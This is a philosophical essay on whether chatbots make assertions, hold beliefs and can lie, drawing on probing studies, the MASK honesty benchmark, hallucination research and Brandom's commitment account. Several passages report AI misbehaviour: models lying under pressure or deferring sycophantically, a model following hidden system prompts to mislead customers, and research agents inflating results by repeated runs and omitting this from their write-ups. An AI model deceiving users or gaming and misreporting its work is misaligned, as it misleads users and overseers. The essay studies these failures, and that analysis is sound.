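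Later work complicates this picture. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler attributed the trouble with negation to models representing truth in two dimensions, one of which registers whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. The paper's own experiments, on small models, show that a single direction captures less of the available information where a model has learned fewer of the facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions appear in earlier layers of a network for factual questions than for reasoning, and that simply instructing a model to judge correctness changes them considerably.

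Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. To collect examples, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted the switch as a lie.

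It is debatable whether a model is lying when it switches its answer because an expert disagrees. A student who does so because someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees may have changed her mind, in which case she is not lying. If the model did something similar, a probe for falsehood would have nothing to detect. Yet a probe trained on these cases could separate the switched answers from the others almost perfectly, so the model's internal states do differ in some way. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that chatbots represent their own sycophancy, but it might equally be a sign that they represent deference to an expert.

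A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the model has directions that track truthfulness quite generally. But these directions seem to do little to produce truthful answers. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along them and measured how far it favoured a right answer over a wrong one of the same type. Shifting along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while shifting along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The shifts mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured.

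This effect is much weaker than the one Marks and Tegmark found, and the difference in task may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark asked for a verdict on a sentence, while Ying and colleagues asked ordinary questions. A state could control whether a model labels a sentence "true" but have little influence on its answer when someone asks for the capital of Chad, and only that answer looks like an assertion. Of the four requirements, the Llama models do well on accuracy, moderately on coherence and uniformity, and least well on use. It is reasonable to say that they have states somewhat like beliefs. The best chatbots of 2026 are far more capable than any of these models and may well meet the requirements better.

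### Sincere and performative assertions

A sincere speaker says what she believes. A chatbot's sincerity depends on whether its output matches what it represents as true, not on whether the output is accurate. If a chatbot represents Moundou as the capital of Chad and prints "Moundou", it is wrong but not insincere. If it represents N'Djamena as the capital and prints "Moundou" to mislead the user, it is lying, provided that it can assert at all. It could also lie by printing the truth, if it represented Moundou as the capital and printed "N'Djamena" to deceive someone.

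Saying what one doesn't believe is not always insincere. An actor who says on stage "I'm in the biology department" in one sense represents himself as believing it, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion notes, he doesn't invite the audience to think that he does. Chatbots produce a great deal of text of this kind, including stories, practice debates and advertising copy.

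Anthropic uses the distinction in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The constitution's honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which put something forward as true in Claude's own voice. Brainstorming, arguing an assigned side, writing a persuasive essay and playing a role that the user has set up do not count as lying. Such statements are often called performative assertions, meaning that both sides know they do not directly express the speaker's view, much like an actor's line.

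The distinction between performative and sincere assertions depends on the common ground. Suppose a user asks for a story set in Moundou, capital of Chad, and then asks, "Is it really the capital?" The story was performative, but the answer should be sincere, and a chatbot has to tell the difference from the conversation. Anthropic's rule states what the company would regard as a lie, but it does not prove that Claude makes sincere assertions, since a company could write the same rule for a machine that had no beliefs.

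### Testing for lies

Most tests of chatbots' truthfulness measure accuracy, so a model can improve its score just by learning more facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, instead compared what a model outputs with and without pressure. They asked each model neutrally, three times, about facts such as the 2020 US poverty rate (11.4%), adding two indirect questions where the answer was yes or no. They treated consistent answers as the model's belief. A separate prompt then gave the model a reason to state something else. They counted a lie if the model's statement contradicted its belief, but not if it evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

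Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. None of the models whose results they charted was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues attributed the differences in honesty to design and fine-tuning. When they later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases, though this doesn't settle what a model can report about itself.

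Scores have risen sharply since then. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives MASK honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, all from 2026. The forum post *smarter models lie less* reports that more capable models now tend to do better on the test, although its author concedes the correlation is not strong.

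Part of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark. According to Scale Labs, whose parent company helped to create MASK, people wrote the pressure prompts to defeat a specific list of models, most of them from 2024. The standard score is also the proportion of cases without a lie, so a model can raise it by evading more questions (the complaint in the forum post), even though evading a question is not candid.

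A more basic difficulty is that some of the lies may be performative. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, which include pushing a model to deny a well-known fact or stand by an earlier falsehood, and asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation. A user who orders disinformation knows that it is false, so a chatbot that supplies it does not deceive him. It may do serious harm by helping him deceive others, as a ghostwriter would, but it has not clearly lied to anybody. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they built the intent to mislead into their examples and did not check for it separately.

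Instructions that the user can't see make a clearer case. The business that sets up a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows system prompts that instruct it to assert what it knows to be false. The customer doesn't know about the instruction, and nothing in the common ground marks the answer as a performance. The model hasn't malfunctioned either, whereas Bernard Williams's machine must have malfunctioned if its printout departs from its internal state. The model answers a neutral question one way and gives a different answer when its instructions favour a falsehood. That looks a good deal like insincerity, but the model can decide to mislead the customer only if it has intentions about her.

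## Justification and the norms of assertion

A speaker can be sincere and still have no business saying what she says. Suppose the geography teacher has a hunch that it will stay dry on sports day, and tells her class that it will. She isn't lying, but a pupil who gets soaked can fairly complain that she had nothing to go on. Philosophers explain such complaints by a norm of assertion, a rule about when one may assert something. Williamson put the candidates into a single form, "assert *p* only if *p* has property C", and asked what C is. The main answers are:

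- Truth: assert *p* only if *p* is true.
- Belief: assert *p* only if you believe *p*.
- Justification: assert *p* only if you have good enough grounds for believing *p*.
- Knowledge: assert *p* only if you know *p*.

Some philosophers combine the belief and justification norms, so that a speaker may assert *p* only if she justifiably believes it. Jennifer Lackey's version of the justification norm requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe *p*, whether or not she does.

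### Cases that divide the norms

Suppose a fair lottery with a million tickets has been drawn, and neither Ann nor Ben has heard the result. Ann tells Ben, "Your ticket did not win." She is almost certainly right, yet it seems wrong for her to say so outright, and it would still seem wrong if the lottery had more tickets. Williamson explains this by arguing that Ann doesn't know that the ticket lost. Some philosophers doubt that such a claim is always improper, and others think a justification norm explains the case equally well.

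Williamson's other main example is "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining." Under the knowledge norm, a speaker would have to know both halves to assert this properly. But if she knows the second half, it is true, so she doesn't know the first. The truth norm can't explain in this way why the assertion is improper, because the sentence may well be true.

Other cases count against the knowledge norm. A man reads 4.35 on a café clock and tells a friend the time. He is right only by luck, because the clock stopped days ago. A woman says that she has a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it. Neither seems to have spoken improperly. Lackey's example is Stella, a teacher and convinced creationist who recognises that the scientific evidence favours evolution. She tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, which seems the right thing for a teacher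 to say, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it.

| Assertion | Truth | Belief | Justification | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your ticket did not win" | Allowed if it lost | Allowed if Ann believes it | Disputed | Forbidden |
| "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" | Allowed if true | Allowed if believed | Disputed | Forbidden |
| The right time, from a stopped clock | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
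| "I have a cat at home", after the theft | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Stella's lesson | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed by Lackey's version | Forbidden |

Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that the man in the café broke the rule but acted reasonably. Keith DeRose calls an assertion primarily proper if it satisfies the norm, and secondarily proper if the speaker has good reason to think it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion points out that an intuition about whether an assertion is proper could concern either kind of propriety, so two theorists can disagree about whether a case counts against a norm at all. The justification norm needs fewer such repairs, but it has difficulty explaining why a false assertion seems defective even when the speaker had excellent grounds. Marsili answers that such an assertion breaks no rule but fails in its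 aim, which is to describe the world as it is.

Stella's case matters most for machines because her pupils can apparently learn from her something that she doesn't know herself. If so, a chatbot without beliefs could still pass on knowledge, and its lack of belief would not by itself make its claims improper. But Stella understands the evidence and can see that it would be reasonable for her to accept what it supports. It is less clear what would be reasonable for a system that believed nothing.

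### Having reasons and being reliable

"Good enough grounds" can mean reasons the speaker can state. Mikkel Gerken's version of the norm requires such reasons, and stronger ones in some contexts than in others. Someone who dimly remembers making a curry for a vegan dinner may say "There is no cheese in this" to a friend who dislikes cheese, but not to a friend with a deadly allergy to it.

Reliability can also provide grounds for a belief. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe the process. For example, a farmer may judge at a glance whether a ewe is ill and be right nineteen times out of twenty without knowing how she does it.

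A machine is reliable if it has a good record on questions of the same kind, but it is hard to decide which questions count as the same kind. Chatbots seldom get a capital city wrong and often get an obscure person's birthday wrong, so the answer "N'Djamena" looks very reliable when grouped with answers about capitals and less reliable when grouped with answers to factual questions in general. Having reasons requires grounds that support the particular claim. A chatbot will usually offer reasons when asked, but it may also offer them for a false claim, and the reasons it states may not be the ones that produced its answer.

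The lottery also shows that a high success rate is not always enough. If Ann told every ticket holder that he had lost, she would be right 999,999 times in a million. A chatbot prints probable words, but it is not always in Ann's position. Her evidence would be the same if Ben's ticket had won, whereas people would not have written so often that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad if it weren't. The chatbot's answer depends on the fact through those writers. When its training text mentions a detail once or never, that dependence is weak or missing, and the answer is much more like Ann's claim that Ben has lost.

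### Conforming to a norm and being subject to it

Williamson called his rule constitutive, meaning that it makes assertion the act it is. People could drive without speed limits, but they could not castle without the rules of chess. If assertion is like castling, a speaker asserts *p* exactly when, in saying *p*, she is subject to the rule. Members of a community whose only rule for speaking was "say what pleases the chief" would then be performing a different act rather than asserting badly.

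Being subject to a norm is different from conforming to it. A chess player who moves her bishop along a row breaks a rule, but a cleaner who pushes the bishop while dusting neither breaks a rule of chess nor makes a legal move, whichever direction it moves. Similarly, the teacher who lies about the capital is subject to the norm of assertion and violates it, while a talking clock that is always right conforms to the truth norm without being subject to it.

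So a chatbot's accuracy does not settle whether it makes assertions. Error rates bear on whether chatbots would be good asserters, if they assert anything at all. Not everyone agrees, moreover, that assertion has a constitutive norm. Peter Pagin and others suggest that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, and that the ordinary moral rule against misleading people explains why Ann should keep quiet. This explains the lottery case about as well as the knowledge norm does. On this view, a chatbot would still have to represent itself as knowing something to assert it, whatever rules apply to it.

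### What a chatbot's answers are for

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, treat assertion as a norm-governed social practice and argue that an asserter must be open to sanctions from those it deals with. They also require that an asserter's outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that the outputs are there to describe how things are. A thing's history often explains its function. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood.

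According to Butlin and Viebahn, a base model's outputs fail this condition because its training rewards it only for matching text. They allow that a model may meet the condition after fine-tuning for correctness or for "groundedness", which is roughly whether sources support its outputs. Such training changes the network according to whether its answers fit the facts or the sources. Fitting them then helps to explain why the network answers as it does, much as pumping blood helps to explain why hearts exist.

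In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) doubts that fine-tuning on people's ratings has this effect. He describes a chatbot that told a user in 2024 that it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time, it apologised and admitted this. DeVilling argues that because raters prefer confident, complete answers to admissions of ignorance, the training rewards the appearance of reliability. He calls the result "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without concern for the truth. If he were right, chatbots would resemble the people who say what pleases the chief.

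His claim that truth has no influence on this training is too strong. Raters can mark down falsehoods they notice, and developers also choose between models by their accuracy on tests with known answers. A chatbot's answers therefore plausibly have a descriptive function, but guesses can have one too. A candidate who guesses in an exam that the capital of Chad is N'Djamena is trying to get it right, but nobody would hold her to that answer as they would hold a teacher who gave it. The condition therefore distinguishes fine-tuned models from base models, but not assertions from guesses. There is also a good argument that the usual tests lead models to guess.

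### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns base models. Imagine a mixture, half of it valid texts and half plausible errors, and use the model to sort them by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

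error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text. Training tends to keep δ small. For birthdays V/E is small as well, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If the training text never gives somebody's birthday, the model has no way to sort the right date from the others, so it will make errors when it produces dates itself. Under simplifying assumptions, a model trained on text in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

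Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The average score for answering is then *c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. This resembles the curry example, since the threshold sets how good the grounds must be before one should answer.

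Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on four leading models of 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows each model's average score without and with the precaution.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Errors cost 1 point, and the question says so |
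|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The precaution reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was larger, but they still claimed much more than they were entitled to. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

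Models that know more do not necessarily stop making claims they can't support. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that don't exist, found that their responses are a good predictor of how they handle things that are real but rare. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining.

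Models also err by refusing questions they could answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reports Feng and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models do this and also confidently answer questions that have no answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that rewarding refusal too heavily can make a model abstain indiscriminately. It proposes a statistical method that bounds how often the model answers and how likely its answers are to be right. Both bounds are needed, because a model that always abstained would never violate a norm of assertion but would be useless.

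Accurate confidence levels are not enough either. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. DeVilling imagines a model that answers fifty trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets exactly thirty-five right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply is an unqualified "The answer is X", users who take the replies at face value will be wrong fifteen times. To claim no more than it is entitled to, the model would have to say "probably" or offer its answers as guesses.

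### True sentences that mislead

An agent that writes up its own experiments has better access to the evidence than a chatbot answering trivia. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of such agents by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

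Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both described their methods at length but left out that the methods hardly helped, or came largely from earlier work.

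Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so they may largely satisfy the truth norm. Part of the fault is in what they imply, since describing a new method in detail and then giving a high score suggests that the method produced the score. The justification norm explains more of the problem, because the best result from many repeated runs is poor evidence that a method works. Epoch AI's researchers could establish this because they had the transcripts as well as the write-ups. Owen and Bye leave open how much of the agents' behavior was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

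### Certificates for public claims

People who ask a chatbot about public life usually have nothing like those transcripts. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) imagines a citizen who asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. He argues that where the stakes are high, a machine should answer yes or no only if it can present a certificate, a record of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge. If its grounds don't support exactly one side, it must answer "Undetermined". That answer describes the machine's grounds and leaves open whether the secretary is corrupt.

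The idea comes from L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who held that one may assert a mathematical claim only after carrying out a construction that proves it. To assert that a number with some property exists, one must produce such a number or a method for finding it. Brouwer would not assert that the digit 7 either does or does not appear infinitely often in π, since nobody had established either. Jülich's demand is similarly stricter than the knowledge norm. An accountant who knows from missing money that somebody in an office is stealing may say so under the knowledge norm, even if she cannot name the thief. Jülich would require a machine making such a claim in public to identify a case.

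Jülich objects to relying on reliability because it belongs to a process, while the citizen needs grounds for this verdict about this secretary. Journalists also make claims that their readers can't check, but a journalist can be identified and made to answer for them afterwards. Nobody may be clearly answerable for a machine's claims, so Jülich wants the grounds to come with the claim. An ordinary list of sources would not be enough, because sources can be genuine and relevant without supporting the verdict.

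A certificate would also show what standard the verdict rests on. In Jülich's example, the citizen accepts a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms, but asks why corruption counts as serious only above $500,000. The certificate records the threshold and how the system applied it, and the institution that chose the threshold has to defend it. Jülich also distinguishes what a system can certify about its own computation, such as that a score lies within a range, from grounds for a claim about the secretary. A system could certify the score's range without having grounds for the claim.

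Requiring a system to give a verdict in every case would defeat the purpose of requiring justification. The system would need a method for deciding every case, and for many public questions no such method exists. Its designers would then have to issue verdicts without grounds, treat a failure to prove corruption as proof of innocence, or quietly drop the hard cases.

Whether citizens would use the certificates is less certain. Jülich cites an experiment by Knor and colleagues in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to check an answer to a political question. He takes this as a reason to require grounds in advance, but it also suggests that most people would not read the certificates. Much of their value would then depend on auditors and journalists. The proposal does not depend on whether machines can assert, and a certificate would not make a machine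 a speaker.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematics already has something close to Jülich's certificates. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of major results, and the program Lean has checked these proofs. Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results. It makes no difference whether a professor or a language model wrote it. If the ants in the sand happened to trace a complete Lean proof, Lean would accept it too, although nobody would have asserted the theorem.

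When a machine produces a formally checked proof, the justification for the theorem does not depend on the machine's standing. The proof provides a reason for that particular theorem, and the checker is extremely reliable, so justification by reasons and justification by reliability coincide. Readers still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the English summary, but they can do so without trusting the machine. A checked proof is also poor evidence that the machine has asserted anything, because the theorem would be equally well justified if it had not.

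Outside mathematics, a proof is only as reliable as its premises. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one. Alglave and Cousot define the conditions under which a system may rely on such a record, including current evidence and authority to act. They encode theorems of their framework in Lean. But whoever builds the software supplies the passport rules and decides how to interpret the messages and which sources support which claims, and the framework does not verify these choices.

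They also consider a safeguard that must decide what to allow from limited observations. To be sound, it may accept an action only if the action would be acceptable in every situation consistent with those observations. For example, if the available services can't distinguish a valid passport from a cancelled one, the safeguard has to refuse both whenever the difference matters.

Checking of this kind covers a good part of what agents report about their own work. "All the tests passed" has a public warrant if a log shows the tests passing on the current version of the code, until somebody changes the code. Such checking covers much less of what people ask chatbots. No program can derive the capital of Chad from axioms, and a formal proof that the cabinet secretary is corrupt would need premises about payments and motives, which her defenders would dispute.

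## Commitments and the exchange of reasons

Most claims, unlike a proof that a program has checked, need someone to defend them. Others may dispute the grounds for a claim, and they look to whoever made it for an answer. Some supporters of the commitment view think this duty to answer and the permission a speaker gives her hearers to rely on her claim are the core of assertion.

The idea behind this account comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In 1956 he argued that when we say somebody knows something, we are placing her in the space of reasons, "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", not describing her inner state. A thermometer's reading rises when a room warms up, and physics explains why. A person's statement that the room is warm also has causes, but other people can ask for her reasons and treat the statement as a reason to open a window.

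In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom turns this picture into a theory of assertion. He treats an assertion as a move in a "game of giving and asking for reasons", much as castling is a move in chess. Any assertion can serve as a reason for another and may need reasons itself. Players therefore have to keep track of what each of them has committed herself to and which of those commitments she is entitled to.

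### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

One commitment brings others with it. Someone who asserts that a swatch of cloth is red ought also to accept that it is coloured, whether or not this has occurred to her. Brandom allows for the occasional belief from which nothing follows, such as that cows look goofy. But if nothing ever followed from anything a person said, we could infer nothing else about her from her words and would have no reason to count them as claims. A parrot that squawks "That's red" is in this position. As Brandom points out, it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet", so it has not committed itself to anything.

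A speaker is entitled to a commitment if she has adequate grounds for it, such as a good argument or having seen clearly that it is true. People often have commitments without entitlement. The teacher who told her class, on a hunch, that sports day would be dry is committed to that claim but not entitled to it, because she has nothing to support it. If commitment and entitlement always went together, there would be no point in asking anyone for reasons.

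Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A speaker can still be committed to both, as people who contradict themselves are, but she is then entitled to neither. Brandom uses incompatibility to define a kind of entailment. If I(*p*) is the set of all claims incompatible with *p*, then

*p* entails *q* if I(*q*) ⊆ I(*p*)

A claim *p* entails a claim *q* when everything that rules out *q* also rules out *p*. For example, whatever rules out a swatch's being red also rules out its being vermilion, so "vermilion" entails "red". "Red" does not entail "vermilion", because being crimson rules out being vermilion but not being red.

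Some reasons are weaker. Dark clouds may entitle someone to say that it will rain, but she can decline to say so without contradicting herself. Brandom calls such inferences permissive and regards them as a generalised form of induction. Inferences that pass on commitment, such as the one from "red" to "coloured", generalise deduction.

### Keeping score on a copper wire

Suppose Nadia, an electrician, tells her colleague Tom that a wire is wholly copper. This also commits her to the claims that the wire conducts electricity and that it is not aluminium, because both follow from its being copper. The second claim does not follow from the first, since aluminium conducts too.

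Tom tells a customer that the wire will conduct. Then he finds a delivery note that lists it as copper-clad aluminium, aluminium with a thin coat of copper. He tells Nadia that the wire must be aluminium underneath. She replies that she has measured and weighed it, and that its density is about nine grams per cubic centimetre, whereas aluminium's is less than three. Tom concedes. The table shows the score from his point of view.

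| Move | Nadia's commitments | Her entitlement | Tom's commitments and entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia claims that the wire is wholly copper | Copper; conducts; not aluminium | Yes, by default | None yet |
| Tom tells the customer that it conducts | The same | Yes | Conducts: entitled, on Nadia's word |
| Tom cites the note and claims an aluminium core | The same | In doubt | Aluminium core: entitled, by the note. Conducts: still entitled, but no longer on Nadia's word |
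| Nadia reports the weight | The same | Yes, by measurement | Aluminium core: no longer entitled |
| Tom gives way | The same | Yes | Copper; conducts; not aluminium: entitled, by her measurement |

Tom cannot keep relying on Nadia's word while claiming that the wire has an aluminium core. According to *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018), a hearer may normally defend a claim by saying that someone else asserted it, leaving that person to justify it, but not if he has asserted something incompatible with it. Tom can still claim that the wire conducts, but only because copper-clad aluminium also conducts.

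Nadia keeps her own score. She had weighed the wire before Tom found the note, so on her score she was entitled to her claim throughout. There is no official scorer to settle the difference, so they can reconcile their scores only by exchanging more reasons. On Brandom's account, if Tom says at the end that Nadia knew the wire was copper, he treats her as committed and entitled to the claim, and he commits himself to it too.

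### A claim stands until someone challenges it

Tom could rely on Nadia's claim by default, without her giving reasons first. She had to defend it only when he produced a reason against it. If speakers had to justify every claim before making it, they would first have to justify the claims they gave as reasons, and so could never make any claim at all.

According to Shapiro, Brandom gives a challenged speaker several ways to respond. She can infer her claim from other claims she is entitled to make, appeal to what she has observed, or defer to someone else who asserted it. She can also show that the challenger isn't entitled to his objection, but she doesn't have to. Nadia, for example, can report the weight of the wire without explaining how the delivery note came to be wrong. A speaker who has no answer must withdraw her claim.

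Philosophers disagree about what counts as a challenge. For Brandom, a challenge is an incompatible claim that seems, at first sight, equally entitled to acceptance. Tom's delivery note qualifies, but a customer who only asks "Are you sure?" has given Nadia no reason to reconsider. Michael Rescorla prefers a view on which any request for justification counts. On either view, a challenge can be out of place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion gives the example of someone questioning what the conversation has already settled.

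Rescorla also drops every rule about when a speaker may make an assertion. The only rules left require her to defend a claim or take it back once it is challenged. On this view the teacher with the hunch did nothing wrong, as an asserter, until a pupil asked how she knew. The chatbot that gave a user the time in Tokyo, and admitted when challenged that it could not know it, also did nothing wrong. That seems too lenient, since a user who never thinks to challenge the chatbot gets the wrong time. Shapiro's discussion of Brandom supplies part of a remedy. A speaker who makes claims lightly and withdraws them whenever somebody objects may lose the authority that lets others rely on her word, but this protects only people who know her record.

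Other versions of the commitment view start from the penalty for being wrong. Peirce's model was the affidavit, a sworn statement whose signer faces consequences if it proves false. Shapiro argues that a penalty doesn't explain the duty to give reasons. Suppose a detective declares that he will eat his hat if Smith isn't guilty. If someone offers a proof of Smith's innocence, he has to answer it or eat the hat. But if someone only asks why he thinks Smith is guilty, "Just wait and you'll see" seems an acceptable reply, though it would be a poor one from someone who had asserted that Smith was guilty.

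The choice between these versions matters for machines because it is far easier to get a chatbot to give reasons on demand than to penalize it for being wrong. However, Brandom's version requires a speaker to be obliged to give reasons, and giving them does not show that she is obliged to. His account of promising, which Shapiro extends to assertion, also lets others hold a speaker responsible if she fails to meet her obligation.

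### The same exchange with a chatbot

Now suppose Nadia is away, and Tom sends a chatbot a photograph of the wire. It prints that the wire is wholly copper. Unlike the parrot, it will add, if Tom asks, that the wire conducts and is not aluminium, and it can explain why the wire could conduct and still be aluminium. The rest of the exchange can go much as before, but there are two ways to keep the score.

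| Move | If the chatbot is a player | If the chatbot is an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| It prints that the wire is wholly copper | It is committed to that and to what follows | It has no commitments, and Tom has some evidence |
| Tom tells the customer that the wire conducts | Tom can defer to the chatbot | Tom must justify the claim himself, perhaps from the chatbot's record |
| Tom types in what the delivery note says | The chatbot's entitlement is in doubt | Tom has conflicting evidence |
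| It points out the symbol Cu on the wire's covering | It has defended its claim | Tom has a new fact to check |
| In a new conversation next day, it prints that the wire is aluminium | It has contradicted itself | Tom has an unreliable instrument |

The printed words are the same in both columns, so we cannot tell from them which score is right. The last row is the hardest for anyone who favours the middle column. As Shapiro explains, an assertion changes what a speaker is answerable for until she withdraws it, so Nadia is still bound by her claim the next day even if she has forgotten making it. A chatbot with no record of yesterday's conversation might be bound in the same way, but only if yesterday's and today's outputs came from the same speaker.

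Some philosophers who work with Sellars's and Brandom's ideas would keep the score in the right-hand column. They regard AI systems as sophisticated tools that cannot undertake commitments, because they cannot understand themselves as bound by anything. People use a machine's outputs as premises, but they also use a voltmeter's readings that way. If the chatbot is an instrument, Tom has to justify what he tells the customer. An electrician can learn how a voltmeter works and test it against another one, but nobody can fully trace how a chatbot arrived at "copper", so Tom may have little to offer except the chatbot's past success.

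The view is plausible for voltmeters, but it is less clear how a chatbot could show that it understood itself to be bound by its commitments. The view's defenders allow that future systems might qualify, but admit they do not know exactly which abilities would be enough. Leighton makes a related point in *Do LLMs Speak?*, that theories built around human speakers often fit badly with systems that talk fluently but lack a speaker's mental equipment.

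Inferentialism, Brandom's theory that words get their meaning from their role in reasoning, may fit language models better than most theories of meaning do. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that it suits these models, partly because philosophers can use it to discuss what a model's sentences mean without first deciding whether the model has intentions or is conscious. Arai and Tsugawa also think that fine-tuning on people's ratings adds a normative element, since it adjusts the model to what people accept.

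They go too far when they argue that language models work without representations of the world. Othello-GPT's internal board is good evidence against this. Brandom does not think that inferences between sentences are enough for meaning in general. He calls the view that they are enough "hyperinferentialism", and finds it plausible at most for some abstract mathematical concepts. His own account also includes the circumstances in which people apply a word, such as seeing something red, and the practical consequences of applying it.

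Inferentialism could explain why a chatbot's sentence means that the wire is copper without showing that the chatbot has undertaken a commitment, because the meaning may come from the commitments of the people whose language it uses. Poibeau uses Brandom to separate similar questions in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*. A model may refer to something and still produce false or unstable claims about it, so Poibeau shifts attention from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability.

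### Following a rule or matching a pattern

The article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* gives a more general argument that language models are not players. Sambrotta (2026) defends and extends this argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. Both rely on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits one.

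Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. He writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then 1,004 and 1,008. He has made a mistake, but if his rule were just whatever pattern his behaviour showed, he would have correctly followed the rule "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". A pattern in what someone does cannot by itself make any of it wrong. Brandom calls the attempt to reduce rules to such patterns "regularism". Supposing that the pupil consults a rule in his head doesn't help either, because he would need a second rule for applying the first, and a third for applying the second. Brandom argues instead that right and wrong come from a social practice in which people treat what others do as correct or incorrect.

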